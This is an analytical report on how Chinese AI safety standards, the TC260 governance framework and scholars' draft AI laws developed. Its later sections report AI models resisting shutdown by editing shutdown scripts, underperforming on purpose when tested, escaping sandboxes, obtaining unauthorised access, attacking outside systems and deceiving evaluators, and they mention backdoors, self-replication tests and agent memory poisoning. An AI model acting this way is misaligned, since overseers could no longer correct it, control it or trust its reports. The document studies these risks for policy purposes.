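Companies follow TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 because of model filing, in which providers of public AI services submit safety results to CAC before launch. TC260-003 was never a law or a national standard, and GB/T 45654 is only a recommended national standard. TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), tells companies to assess themselves by its methods when they file and to submit the report. SESEC describes it as a supporting text for Article 17 of the generative AI rule, which requires the security assessment but doesn't define it.

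For each requirement, the company or an outside firm it hires records "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. If the company does the assessment itself, at least three people sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part. One person may fill two of these roles.

A company can depart from TC260-003 if it explains why and proves that its own method is just as safe. It can also admit that it falls short and describe how it plans to catch up, and its report then concludes that it "partially" meets the requirements. TC260-003 doesn't specify whether CAC will accept such a report. Officials can delay a filing until they are satisfied, so a company with a launch date has good reason to meet every pass mark.

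The company writes its own question bank, so it could choose easy questions. It also runs its own checks on training data that outsiders never see. Filing forces it to produce a report, but it is harder to know how much work went into the report. In an introduction to its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET questioned how enforceable the stricter requirements were when Chinese companies were competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

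### A label with a mandatory standard

CAC paired its rule on labelling AI-generated content with a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, and both took effect in September 2025. The rule creates the duty to label, and the standard specifies what visible labels look like and which fields go into a file's metadata, the hidden information stored with it. According to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, this is the only mandatory standard among the four main generative AI standards of 2025.

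The labelling methods started out with much less authority. TC260 published a practice guide on labelling in 2023. That October, its draft safety requirements told companies to follow the guide and listed visible text, hidden watermarks and file metadata among the methods. The final document dropped the list and referred companies to national regulations and standards. By 2025, a mandatory standard covered visible labels and metadata. An engineer who helped write a minor guide in 2023 may therefore have influenced a legal obligation two years later.

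Labels suit a mandatory standard because an inspector can check whether a file has one. It's much harder to write a clear pass-or-fail test for whether a model might deceive its developers.

### Who wrote the requirements

Standards name their drafters, which makes expert influence easier to trace. TC260-003 lists 35 organisations. The 2025 standard lists 41, by a rough count 23 companies, 8 universities and 10 state institutes and laboratories. The companies include Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities took part, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the MIIT centre that is now building its own safety benchmark.

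The 2025 standard lists more than 80 main drafters, including the law professor Zhang Linghan, who was also a drafter of TC260-003. This is better evidence of her influence than committee seats, because it ties her to a specific text that companies have to deal with. But it doesn't show which passages she wrote or whether her colleagues took her advice.

The May 2024 comment draft left the space for drafters' names blank. Commenters could only guess who had written it, although most could have looked up the names on the earlier document.

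The requirements changed across four versions: TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), the 2024 technical document, the draft national standard (SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2024), and the final standard.

| Subject | October 2023 draft | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft | April 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
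| Data sources over the 5 percent limit | Blacklisted | Not collected or used | Same | Same |
| Errors in answers | Forbidden | To be reduced | Same | Same |
| Building on another company's model | Only if that model is filed | Same | No provision | No provision |
| After a major update | New assessment and new filing | New in-house assessment | Same | Same |
| Supply of chips and software | No provision | Must assess its stability | Same | No provision |
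| Deception, self-replication, weapons | No provision | One sentence | No provision | No provision |
| Test methods | Required | Required | Reference appendix | Much longer reference appendix, with the 90 percent mark also in the main text |

CAC's final rule of July 2023 no longer required perfect accuracy, but three months later TC260's draft again forbade "erroneous content". By February 2024 the committee had changed the draft to match the rule. Companies may have complained again, or somebody may have noticed that the draft was stricter than the rule it was meant to support.

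Other changes also helped companies. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* notes that the February document let them train on what users typed if they offered an easy way to opt out, whereas the draft had required users' prior agreement. The numbers for the keyword and question banks stayed the same. As with the generative AI rule, the regulator's side eased practical burdens but kept the controls on content.

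It is less clear why the chip requirement disappeared, because the published versions give no reasons. Companies that depended on American chips would have had trouble showing that their supply was stable, and more than half of the drafting organisations were companies. But the security agencies also had an interest in the text.

### One sentence on extreme risks

The February 2024 document is the only version that names the dangers AI safety researchers worry about most. In a sentence in Chapter 4, it asks companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to "exercise caution" toward AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also asks them to focus on the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

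The sentence in Chapter 4 had no test attached, because a company's assessment had to cover only Chapters 5 to 8. The 31 risks did not include deception, self-replication or weapons. A company could therefore file a model with a perfect score without testing it for any of them.

The sentence first appeared in February, so someone added it after the October draft. TC260 removed it by the May draft, less than three months later and before the public could comment on the national standard, and did not restore it afterwards.

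One innocent explanation is that an assessor must be able to check the requirements in a national standard, and can't check an instruction to "exercise caution". TC260 was also preparing its AI Safety Governance Framework, a text without legal force that covered such risks and was released that September. Some drafters may also have thought the sentence premature or worried about where it might lead. The texts don't show which, if any, of these explanations is right.

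Some of the experts who drafted the 2025 standard took extreme risks seriously, but their involvement was evidently not enough to get a test for these risks included. Zhang and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing are both listed as drafters. They later co-wrote an article in *Science* that mentioned "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models and urged more caution with the most advanced ones, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported.

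### Do the tests measure politics or danger?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argued in 2025 that the standard puts the regime's political security first. He warned Western researchers not to treat Chinese companies' safety promises as evidence of shared concerns, because 10 of the 17 companies that signed the industry alliance's commitments in December 2024 had also contributed to this standard.

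Colville's best evidence is the sample questions that an important body in the drafting process helped create, which were marketed as a supplement to the standard. In them, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of terrorism and extremism. Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's named some programmes but also promoted the official line. These are the kind of answers the standard rewards, but the test was small and can't show that the standard caused them.

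In *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says that China demands more testing before release than the United States does, but that its rules focus on information control and data protection. California's law, by contrast, makes companies plan for an AI system that escapes human control or kills a large number of people.

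The criticism is right about extreme risks, but the standard is less narrowly political than it suggests. The standard sets a higher minimum number of questions for discrimination than for "core values", a category that includes terrorism and violence as well as subversion. It also requires regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and protection against attacks on the model. How political the test becomes in practice depends partly on the 870 questions that each company chooses.

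A company could test whether its model helps with weapons under the existing list, since instructions for making a nerve agent would arguably count as endangering national security or promoting terrorism. But nothing requires a company to include such a question, and because results are averaged, a failure would have little effect on the overall score.

Testing for the other dangers would take more than new questions, because asking a chatbot whether it would copy itself reveals little about what it would do with access to a server. In a more realistic test in 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab gave AI agents tasks in which copying themselves might seem useful, such as when their computing resources were about to shrink. The researchers tracked whether each model formed the intention to copy itself, made a copy and checked that it worked. Concordia AI reported that more than half of the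 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The lab's director now chairs WG9, so the group has access to people who know how to build such a test.

### The standards now in preparation

TC260 has been planning for these risks since at least January 2025, when it published a draft map of 24 current and future AI safety standards. Some concerned the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Concordia AI found that others would cover loss of control, alignment, agents and risk assessment. One proposed guide would deal with "guardrails" against loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone had started writing it.

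TC260 first finished a more conventional document, its guidelines on AI emergencies, released on 22 September 2025. They sort incidents into four levels of severity and set out how companies should prepare, respond and report to regulators. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is a level-two incident, for example, and large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is level one. The guidelines cover cyberattacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model, but they mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention loss of control. They do classify an AI system that shares hacking techniques as a "content security" problem, which shows that CAC's oldest category can be extended to cover a dangerous capability.

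Sheehan reports that WG9 is leading many of the newer standards, and expects the group to become important in how the Chinese state deals with frontier risks. WG9 is probably the place to start for safety researchers who want a test for deception or weapons. Concordia AI is a member, so at least one safety organisation can take part in its work.

MIIT set up its own committee for AI standards in December 2024. The founding plan, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, gives the secretariat to CAICT and draws members from companies, institutes, universities and associations. In March 2025 the committee published a draft guide that included standards on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), risk classification and the safety of agents, and planned to complete them in two to three years. These are industry standards, which rank below national ones. The committee also works on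 hardware, datasets and the adoption of AI.

MIIT announced in August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). That figure covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how much work has gone into safety.

The NDRC, the economic planning agency, made the most recent promise. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its high-technology department, said that China would establish safety standards and ethical guidelines covering the whole life cycle of AI. National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) also reported plans to regularly review how the rules were working, have agencies recognise one another's regulatory results and get companies to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang said several AI safety incidents had occurred worldwide that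 year and called on countries to develop safety standards together, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委* (2026).

If agencies accept one another's results, a single test could satisfy several of them, and the people who write it would gain influence. But Wang's reported remarks didn't name the standards, the committee that would write them or a deadline. The phrase "life cycle" isn't new. The May 2024 draft of the generative AI standard already described its scope as the entire life cycle of a service, but it contained nothing on loss of control.

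Standards for the development stage would matter most for powerful models that a company uses only internally, which the generative AI rule exempts. TC260 or MIIT could write a good test for these models fairly soon. But a recommended standard binds companies mainly through the filing process, and a company files only when it wants to offer a service to the public. The test would therefore be voluntary unless CAC extends the filing duty or the government makes the new standards mandatory.

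## The AI Safety Governance Framework and extreme risks

In May 2024, TC260 dropped the only sentence on extreme risks from its draft standard for generative AI. Less than four months later it published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covered these risks at more length but is voluntary for companies. TC260 has released a new version every September since, during a national cybersecurity week organised by CAC. Each version lists risks and then countermeasures, so comparing the three shows roughly when the committee took up a concern and what it proposed to do about it.

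### Who wrote the three versions

CAC guided each version of the framework, but different bodies organised the work. TC260 led the first version and collected opinions from across the AI field, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For version 2.0, CAC's emergency response centre, CNCERT, worked with research institutes and companies, according to Jiang's *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (2025). For version 3.0, TC260 worked with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a think tank under CAC, CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre, and other institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

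The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) names no contributors, but Version 2.0 has an acknowledgements section. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that this section names the most influential technical organisations close to the government, leading research laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Outsiders cannot tell who proposed which passage, as is also the case with the drafters named on TC260's standards. A laboratory that had worked with CNCERT in 2025 could not count on being asked again in 2026, when other bodies were in charge.

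### Loss of control

The table compares some of the main passages. Those for version 3.0 come from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI may one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control | The same, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Some models have already refused to shut down or hidden what they did |
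| Where it appears | Last of the ethical risks | A governance principle, and first in an appendix on trustworthy AI | A governance principle, and among the defects of models |
| Weapons | Non-experts would need far less skill to make and use them | Terrorists could obtain the knowledge through AI | Call for agreed norms on catastrophic risks |
| Open models | Flaws spread to models built on them | Criminals could more easily train "malicious models" | Users can remove the safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |

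Version 1.0 listed loss of control last among the risks, after discrimination and changes to the social order. A chart at the back of the document matches each risk with a countermeasure. For loss of control, TC260 proposed only that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments, should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls could help a ministry switch off a faulty system but would do little about a model that had copied itself elsewhere. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted at the time that the technical measures largely failed to address the most advanced risks.

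The 2025 version of the framework gave extreme risks more weight. It added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Sheehan and Singer found that the framework also recommended keeping the final decision in human hands and having "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" ready for extreme situations.

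By September 2026, TC260 was describing loss of control partly as something that had already happened. It classed loss of control, along with hallucination and weak safeguards, as a safety problem of the model itself, under the heading of behaviour that departs from expectations. TC260 wrote that, to finish a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Engineers can test for most of these behaviours, but they can hardly test for self-awareness.

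Version 3.0 also undermines the main remedy in version 2.0, a one-click control, which is of little use if the model can disable it. In a separate box, TC260 reports that some models responded to a shutdown order by changing or disabling the shutdown script to continue working. TC260 also warns that such behaviour makes safety tests less valid, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. China's pre-launch tests have the same weakness, since they mostly judge a model by its answers to a bank of questions.

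In 2024 the committee promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding passage in 2026 adds risks to human survival and development.

### Where the concerns came from

TC260 cites no research for the passage on loss of control in version 1.0, but its drafters could easily have come across the idea. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in May 2024, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Its co-authors included Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, all connected with Tsinghua University. According to Concordia AI, the state news agency Xinhua cited the paper that July in an article about AI agents deceiving people and escaping control. Version 1.0 came out less than two months later.

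TC260 already knew of these dangers before the paper appeared, because the committee's February 2024 document on generative AI had mentioned AI that might deceive humans or copy itself. The paper may still have helped any official who wanted to keep the subject in a government text, since they could now point to some of China's most respected scientists and to an article in state media.

Version 3.0 is easier to match with particular findings. TC260 attributes the incidents in its box on unexpected behaviour to "industry reports" without naming a model or a laboratory, but it gives enough detail to make a good guess:

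- The altered shutdown scripts resemble a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, in which OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script so that it could continue solving maths problems.
- The models that did worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested resemble findings from Apollo Research, a British evaluation group. In 2024 it reported that one of Anthropic's models had deliberately failed arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities.
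- The models that broke out of a test environment to improve their scores, and then entered a real system outside it, resemble an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

The OpenAI incident is the closest match. China Central Television's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) reports that an agent in a cybersecurity exercise got around its restrictions, broke into another company's systems, deceived the evaluators and tried to hide that it had cheated. No human had told it to do any of this. A United Nations scientific panel described the case on 21 September under a title about the risk of losing human control. Version 3.0 had come out a week before, so TC260 must have relied on earlier reports.

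If this reading is right, an incident in July was reflected in an official Chinese text by mid-September. Laboratory research on its own seems to have had a slower effect. In June 2024, for example, researchers at Renmin University and Tencent's WeChat published a paper reporting cases in which strong models deceived the weaker models supervising them. Version 1.0, released three months later, contains nothing about models deceiving their evaluators.

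The preface to version 3.0 raises a newer worry, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, speeding up progress. TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of this, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The subject had come up that summer at a safety forum in Shanghai organised by Concordia AI, where the speakers included Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. TC260 could have picked up the idea there or from many other places, since leading AI companies were discussing it openly by then.

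### Biological and chemical weapons

The first version was more specific about weapons than about loss of control. TC260 warned in 2024 that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposed that developers keep sensitive material on these weapons out of their training data and get better at tracing what their systems are ultimately used for.

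In 2025 the drafters added that extremists and terrorists could get dangerous knowledge through "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Sheehan and Singer consider this passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably includes knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The drafters still proposed excluding sensitive data from training. That doesn't really address the new danger, because a model that can search for documents may find what its developers left out. It would also be hard to remove every dangerous fact about chemistry and biology without making the model worse at legitimate science.

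The general principles of version 3.0 call for active research into "consensus norms" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The sentence doesn't specify who should agree or the level of risk at which a company should stop.

On 15 September 2026, a day after the release of version 3.0 of the framework, a journalist asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that someone might use AI to make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the framework and to China's general commitment to safe AI, according to Yicai, but did not assess the biological risk. Concordia AI noted that China's 2025 arms control white paper flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but not AI-assisted biological or nuclear weapons or cyberattacks.

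### Open and closed models

Most leading Chinese developers release at least some models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. The government has generally supported this, and version 1.0 recommended releasing AI technologies as open source. It discussed the drawbacks only indirectly, as flaws that pass from a foundation model to the products built on it.

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, but they were disappointed that its only remedy was to assess more carefully how flaws spread. In 2026, TC260 said more bluntly that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that its developer can't patch every copy.

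In the same paragraph, TC260 criticises closed models, whose developers design the safeguards alone. It says that outsiders find these safeguards hard to audit, that users can't adjust them, and that the models are poor at telling legitimate requests from dangerous ones. Some of this criticism is fair on safety grounds, but it also suits Chinese companies, which compete with closed American models.

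Both sides could cite events from that summer. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to investigate the intrusion into its systems by OpenAI's agents because the more restricted American models were less helpful. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the open-weight developer Moonshot, got past a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. A developer can withdraw or patch a closed model that does this, but it can't recall an open one.

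No one has shown that companies influenced the paragraph. However, Alibaba, which has a direct interest because it publishes many open models, contributed to the previous year's text, version 2.0.

### Agents

Version 1.0 has no section on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software. Version 3.0 lists them first among application risks and includes an appendix on them that runs about nine pages in the Chinese text. TC260 groups their risks under permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. For instance, an agent might use someone else's credentials, or an attacker might plant false information in the memory the agent relies on for later decisions.

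Much of this probably comes from the committee's own research. Earlier in 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents, which identified 11 threats across perception, planning, memory and action. *AI Safety in China* found that the report dealt mostly with near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also proposed limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The 2026 framework uses a similar division, so engineers who worked on the report may have influenced the framework more than anyone who reviewed the finished draft.

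The framework goes further under cybersecurity, where TC260 describes an agent with a legitimate goal that decides by itself to attack a computer system and does so without human help. It says that in a serious case this could cause a large cyber incident without any warning. Chinese regulation has mostly dealt with people who misuse AI, but in this scenario nobody is misusing it, and the user may have asked for something harmless. Safety researchers have argued for years that a capable system could do damage in this way.

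### CAC's statement of September 2026

Two weeks before version 3.0 came out, CAC itself warned of losing control of AI. At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk, according to 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026):

1. technical weaknesses, such as opaque reasoning and bias;
2. rapid gains in ability, which have made "extreme loss of control" a visible risk;
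3. agents with extensive access to a user's computer;
4. misuse, including in biology and genetics;
5. "technological hegemony" by certain countries.

On the second point, Wang said that several large technology companies had recently reported losing control of models. During safety evaluations, agents had bypassed sandboxes and attacked real systems outside them. Wang said the risk called for great vigilance.

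Wang's public statement that the risk is serious matters more than another sentence in a voluntary framework would, because Wang is a deputy director of the bureau that probably drafted the 2023 rule on generative AI. The bureau's staff will already have heard this view if they revise that rule or write one on agents. But Wang did not announce any new duty or test.

Wang's remark on biology was more cautious. Wang said AI had lowered the barriers to entering fields with high ethical risks, such as biology and genetics, and might lead to research that crosses ethical limits. Concordia AI put loss of control and the combination of AI and biology in the headline of its report on the statement, but Wang spoke of research ethics and did not mention weapons or terrorists. The difference matters because an ethics committee that can stop a reckless scientist has no power over someone working in secret.

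Wang's fifth point included an accusation that certain countries fabricate test reports to smear other countries' AI, which could make model testers' work harder. Wang didn't specify which reports, but the British finding about Kimi K3 was only weeks old. Most of the incidents that seem to have prompted version 3.0 involved American models, and Chinese officials have political reasons to believe reports about those. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that same month that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Officials may be less receptive to a researcher who finds the same behaviour in a Chinese model, particularly if the researcher is foreign.

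### How far the language has spread

Senior officials were expressing similar concerns by 2025. That January, one of China's seven top leaders warned at Davos about unrestrained AI competition, Concordia AI reported. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Version 3.0 contains almost the same phrase, so TC260 was following the leadership on this point.

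Some of the vocabulary may have moved in the other direction, from the technical committee to the Party leadership. Version 1.0 had already divided risks into inherent ones and those that arise in use, and version 2.0 added a category of derivative risks in September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Ten months later, Xi's speech also told officials to watch both the "intrinsic" and the "derivative" risks of AI. The terms are less distinctive than "deep synthesis", and a speechwriter could have taken them from elsewhere. Still, the overlap is one of the few signs that a technical committee's way of sorting risks reached the top of the Party.

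Even so, Chinese leaders do not necessarily agree with researchers who want to slow AI down. Policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). When Anthropic called for slower development that September, the state newspaper Global Times described the call as a "Cold War" tactic. Version 3.0 itself calls AI innovation the first priority.

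### What has become a standard or a rule

China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) carried an interview with Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, who said that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. A company that ignores it may therefore be in an awkward position if an official later asks how it manages its agents. The main proposals have had mixed results:

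| Proposal | Version | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and hidden labels on AI content | 1.0 | A rule and a mandatory standard, in force since September 2025 |
| Emergency response to AI incidents | 1.0 | TC260 guidelines in September 2025, with nothing on loss of control |
| Registration of AI systems above a certain level of ability | 1.0 | CAC's filing duties still depend on serving the public, not on ability |
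| Grading of AI risks | 1.0 in outline, 2.0 in detail | TC260 started recruiting drafters for a standard ten days after version 2.0 |
| Final decisions left to humans | 2.0 | CAC's guidelines on agents, May 2026 |

The labelling standards are a weak example of how quickly the framework turns into requirements, though Sheehan and Singer use them as one. CAC published its draft labelling rule five days after version 1.0 of the framework, and TC260 had issued a guide on labelling in 2023, so the framework probably described work already under way.

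Version 2.0 of the framework grades risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The five levels run from low to "extremely serious". TC260 then invited organisations to help write a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. An expert on loss of control would want to join that group, because the standard's definition of intelligence could decide whether a highly capable model with few users counts as dangerous.

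The agent guidelines, which CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026, come closest to being a binding text on loss of control. They require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and leave the final decision on an agent's actions to the user, as The Straits Times reported. Eight months earlier, Version 2.0 had also called for leaving the final decision to the user. But human control is a common idea in AI ethics, and China's national expert committee had already included it in its 2021 norms.

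Other official texts have changed less. The 2025 standard on generative AI left out extreme risks, and a later revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new binding obligations for developers, as Concordia AI noted.

Part of the difficulty is technical. In an interview carried by 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the three layers of assessment that version 3.0 envisages: companies test themselves, third parties check the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of CAC's data centre said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. Li and Wang both work for bodies that helped write version 3.0, and Wang's comment implies that some of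 the tests it relies on aren't yet in regular use.

### Does academic debate matter?

Observers disagree about how much scholars influenced these developments. Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that academics and prominent commentators in China still debated AI governance intensely, but the government had become much more cautious. It said many of these discussions "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". In its account, CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules and used TC260's annual framework to keep its influence.

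Sheehan and Singer read the same document as evidence of how the party-state learns about a technology before deciding what to do, with help from leading experts on policy, testing and standards. They expected China to turn it into technical standards much faster than the United States had done with a similar voluntary framework from its standards agency, NIST. They thought the detailed work on risks and countermeasures might be giving "real weight" to safety language that had been mostly symbolic.

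The two accounts are partly about different people. Geopolitechs covered public debate among academics and commentators, while Sheehan and Singer covered specialists whom CAC's own bodies had invited to contribute. Geopolitechs also described the first framework as a product of consensus that drew on the whole AI community. An academic whose article doesn't influence the government can still contribute text to the framework through a drafting group.

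Version 3.0 supports Sheehan and Singer's view about learning. In two years, the committee moved from expressing a vague fear of self-aware machines to describing specific behaviour that researchers had observed, and it recognised that this behaviour can make safety tests unreliable. That would have been hard to write without following the research closely. The evidence that learning leads to obligations for companies is much weaker. The agent guidelines are a start, but CAC has not yet required any company to test a model for deception or resistance to shutdown before launching it.

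Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was meant mainly for a domestic audience, even though TC260 publishes an official English translation with each version. They based this partly on CAC's decision to release it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later. That argument is a little weaker for version 3.0, because the foreign ministry cited that version to journalists within a day, shortly before talks between China and the United States where AI was expected to be a major topic.

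The standards in preparation will be a better test of the two views. In May 2026, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended a meeting of TC260's AI safety working group in Shanghai and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). If the group turns the behaviour described in version 3.0 into tests that count for model filing, researchers' findings will become close to a legal requirement.

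## Scholars' draft laws and the national legislature

Chinese law professors have written several complete draft AI laws since 2023, hoping that officials will borrow from them when writing the real law. China still had no national law devoted to AI in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

### Why professors write whole bills

When professors advise CAC on one of its rules, officials control the text. By writing their own bill, professors can choose its structure and decide, for instance, which agency would enforce it and what that agency could forbid. Officials can then copy individual articles without accepting the rest.

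In DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), Graham Webster writes that scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into legislative work and visibly influence the official text. But he also describes an officially commissioned draft that had little influence. In the early 2000s, a government office asked a team of scholars to work on a privacy law, and they produced a draft in 2005. The project then stalled for years. By the time officials returned to it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that little of the draft ended up in the law that took effect in 2021.

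When a law is on the State Council's annual legislative plan, a ministry normally writes the first draft and may ask scholars to study the subject or draft provisions. The State Council then sends the bill to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which usually debates it at three sessions and publishes drafts for comment. NPC committees can also invite experts to meetings and hearings.

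Thirty NPC delegates can jointly propose a bill, so a professor who knows some delegates does not have to wait for a ministry to propose one. Such bills seldom advance quickly. According to Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, delegates submitted 268 bills in 2025, and the legislature referred them to its ten special committees. Wei lists the AI law among the recurring proposals on which the committees had no meaningful news.

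### The main drafts

| Draft | Written by | Released | Strictest controls apply to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI law | Team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), led by Zhou Hui | Version 1.0, August 2023 | Activities on a "negative list" |
| AI law (scholars' draft) | Zhang Linghan and other law scholars | March 2024 | "Critical AI" |
| AI law (expert draft) | Zhejiang University | Version 1.0, September 2026; version 2.0, November 2026 | High-impact tasks; some uses banned outright |

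The CASS draft came out of a research project on AI ethics review and regulation, according to the English translation that Concordia AI organised. In an accompanying explanation, the drafters offered the draft as a reference for legislators and promised a second version.

David Cowhig's *PRC National People's Congress Gathers Inputs for 2027 AI Law Draft* (2026) mentions newer drafts, including version 4.0 of the model law and version 1.1 of a "basic AI law" from Nanjing University. Cowhig, who translates Chinese documents, got this list from ChatGPT, so the version numbers need checking. He did find a news report on the second Zhejiang draft.

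### Licences, grades and a new regulator

The first CASS draft would have required anyone developing or releasing AI on a "negative list" to get a government permit first, while other AI would only have required a filing. The drafters saw this as balancing safety with development. But as Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out in the DigiChina forum, they didn't explain how officials would draw up the list or how it would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. The longer the list, the more Chinese AI research would have needed a permit.

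The CASS team also proposed a national AI office to oversee the whole field. It would have taken over work that CAC, MIIT and other agencies now divide among themselves, so those agencies have a reason to oppose it.

Zhang's group used the category "critical AI" instead. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, notes that the draft's supervision rules give special attention to such systems and that violations carry penalties.

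The Zhejiang team started from a different theory. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, argues that risk does not come from how powerful a machine is. It comes from a mismatch between what the system can do, how reliably it can think, and the task people give it. According to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), the draft grades each of these separately:

- **Ability to act** has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously. The level depends on matters such as which tools the system can use, how long it can run by itself, and whether it can change its digital or physical surroundings.
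- **Cognitive maturity** has four levels, from "basic" to "highly controlled". Assessors look at accuracy, how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it notices unusual inputs, and whether a person can take over.
- **The task** has three levels of impact. A task counts as high-impact by default if it affects life and health, liberty, education and jobs, the courts or public safety, among other things.

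The same model could therefore face light duties for one job and heavy duties for another. Sun gives the example of a fast medical-imaging system with limited reasoning, which a hospital could use for routine scans but should not rely on for difficult diagnoses. If a system performs badly, Sun would move it to simpler work rather than scrap it. Providers would have to assess each version for a particular use and setting, and reassess it when the system or the task changed. Some uses would be illegal at any level.

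The scheme also addresses complaints from companies. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) reported that the draft offers remedies for duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. A permit system like the one in the first CASS draft would probably have added to the procedures before launch.

### Liability and open source

According to CSET's summary, the 2024 draft sets out situations in which developers, providers or users would be liable for the misuse of AI. Version 2.0 of the CASS draft, also from 2024, reduced or removed liability for people who release AI free and open source, provided they explain its functions and risks or have a proper compliance system.

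The Zhejiang drafters' second version covers AI agents that act for a user. The user must be able to define the agent's task, the scope and duration of its authority, and whether it may delegate to others. An agent may not widen its own authority by reinterpreting the task or calling on other tools. Li Wenlong, one of the drafters, gave the example, in the report that Cowhig translated, that an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants can't place an order or pay.

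This rule would also apply to a more alarming failure that TC260 described in version 3.0 of its framework, in which an agent obtains permissions that nobody gave it. But a law can only punish people and companies, so the rule's effect would depend on whether a provider must test for this behaviour before launch or only pay for the damage afterwards.

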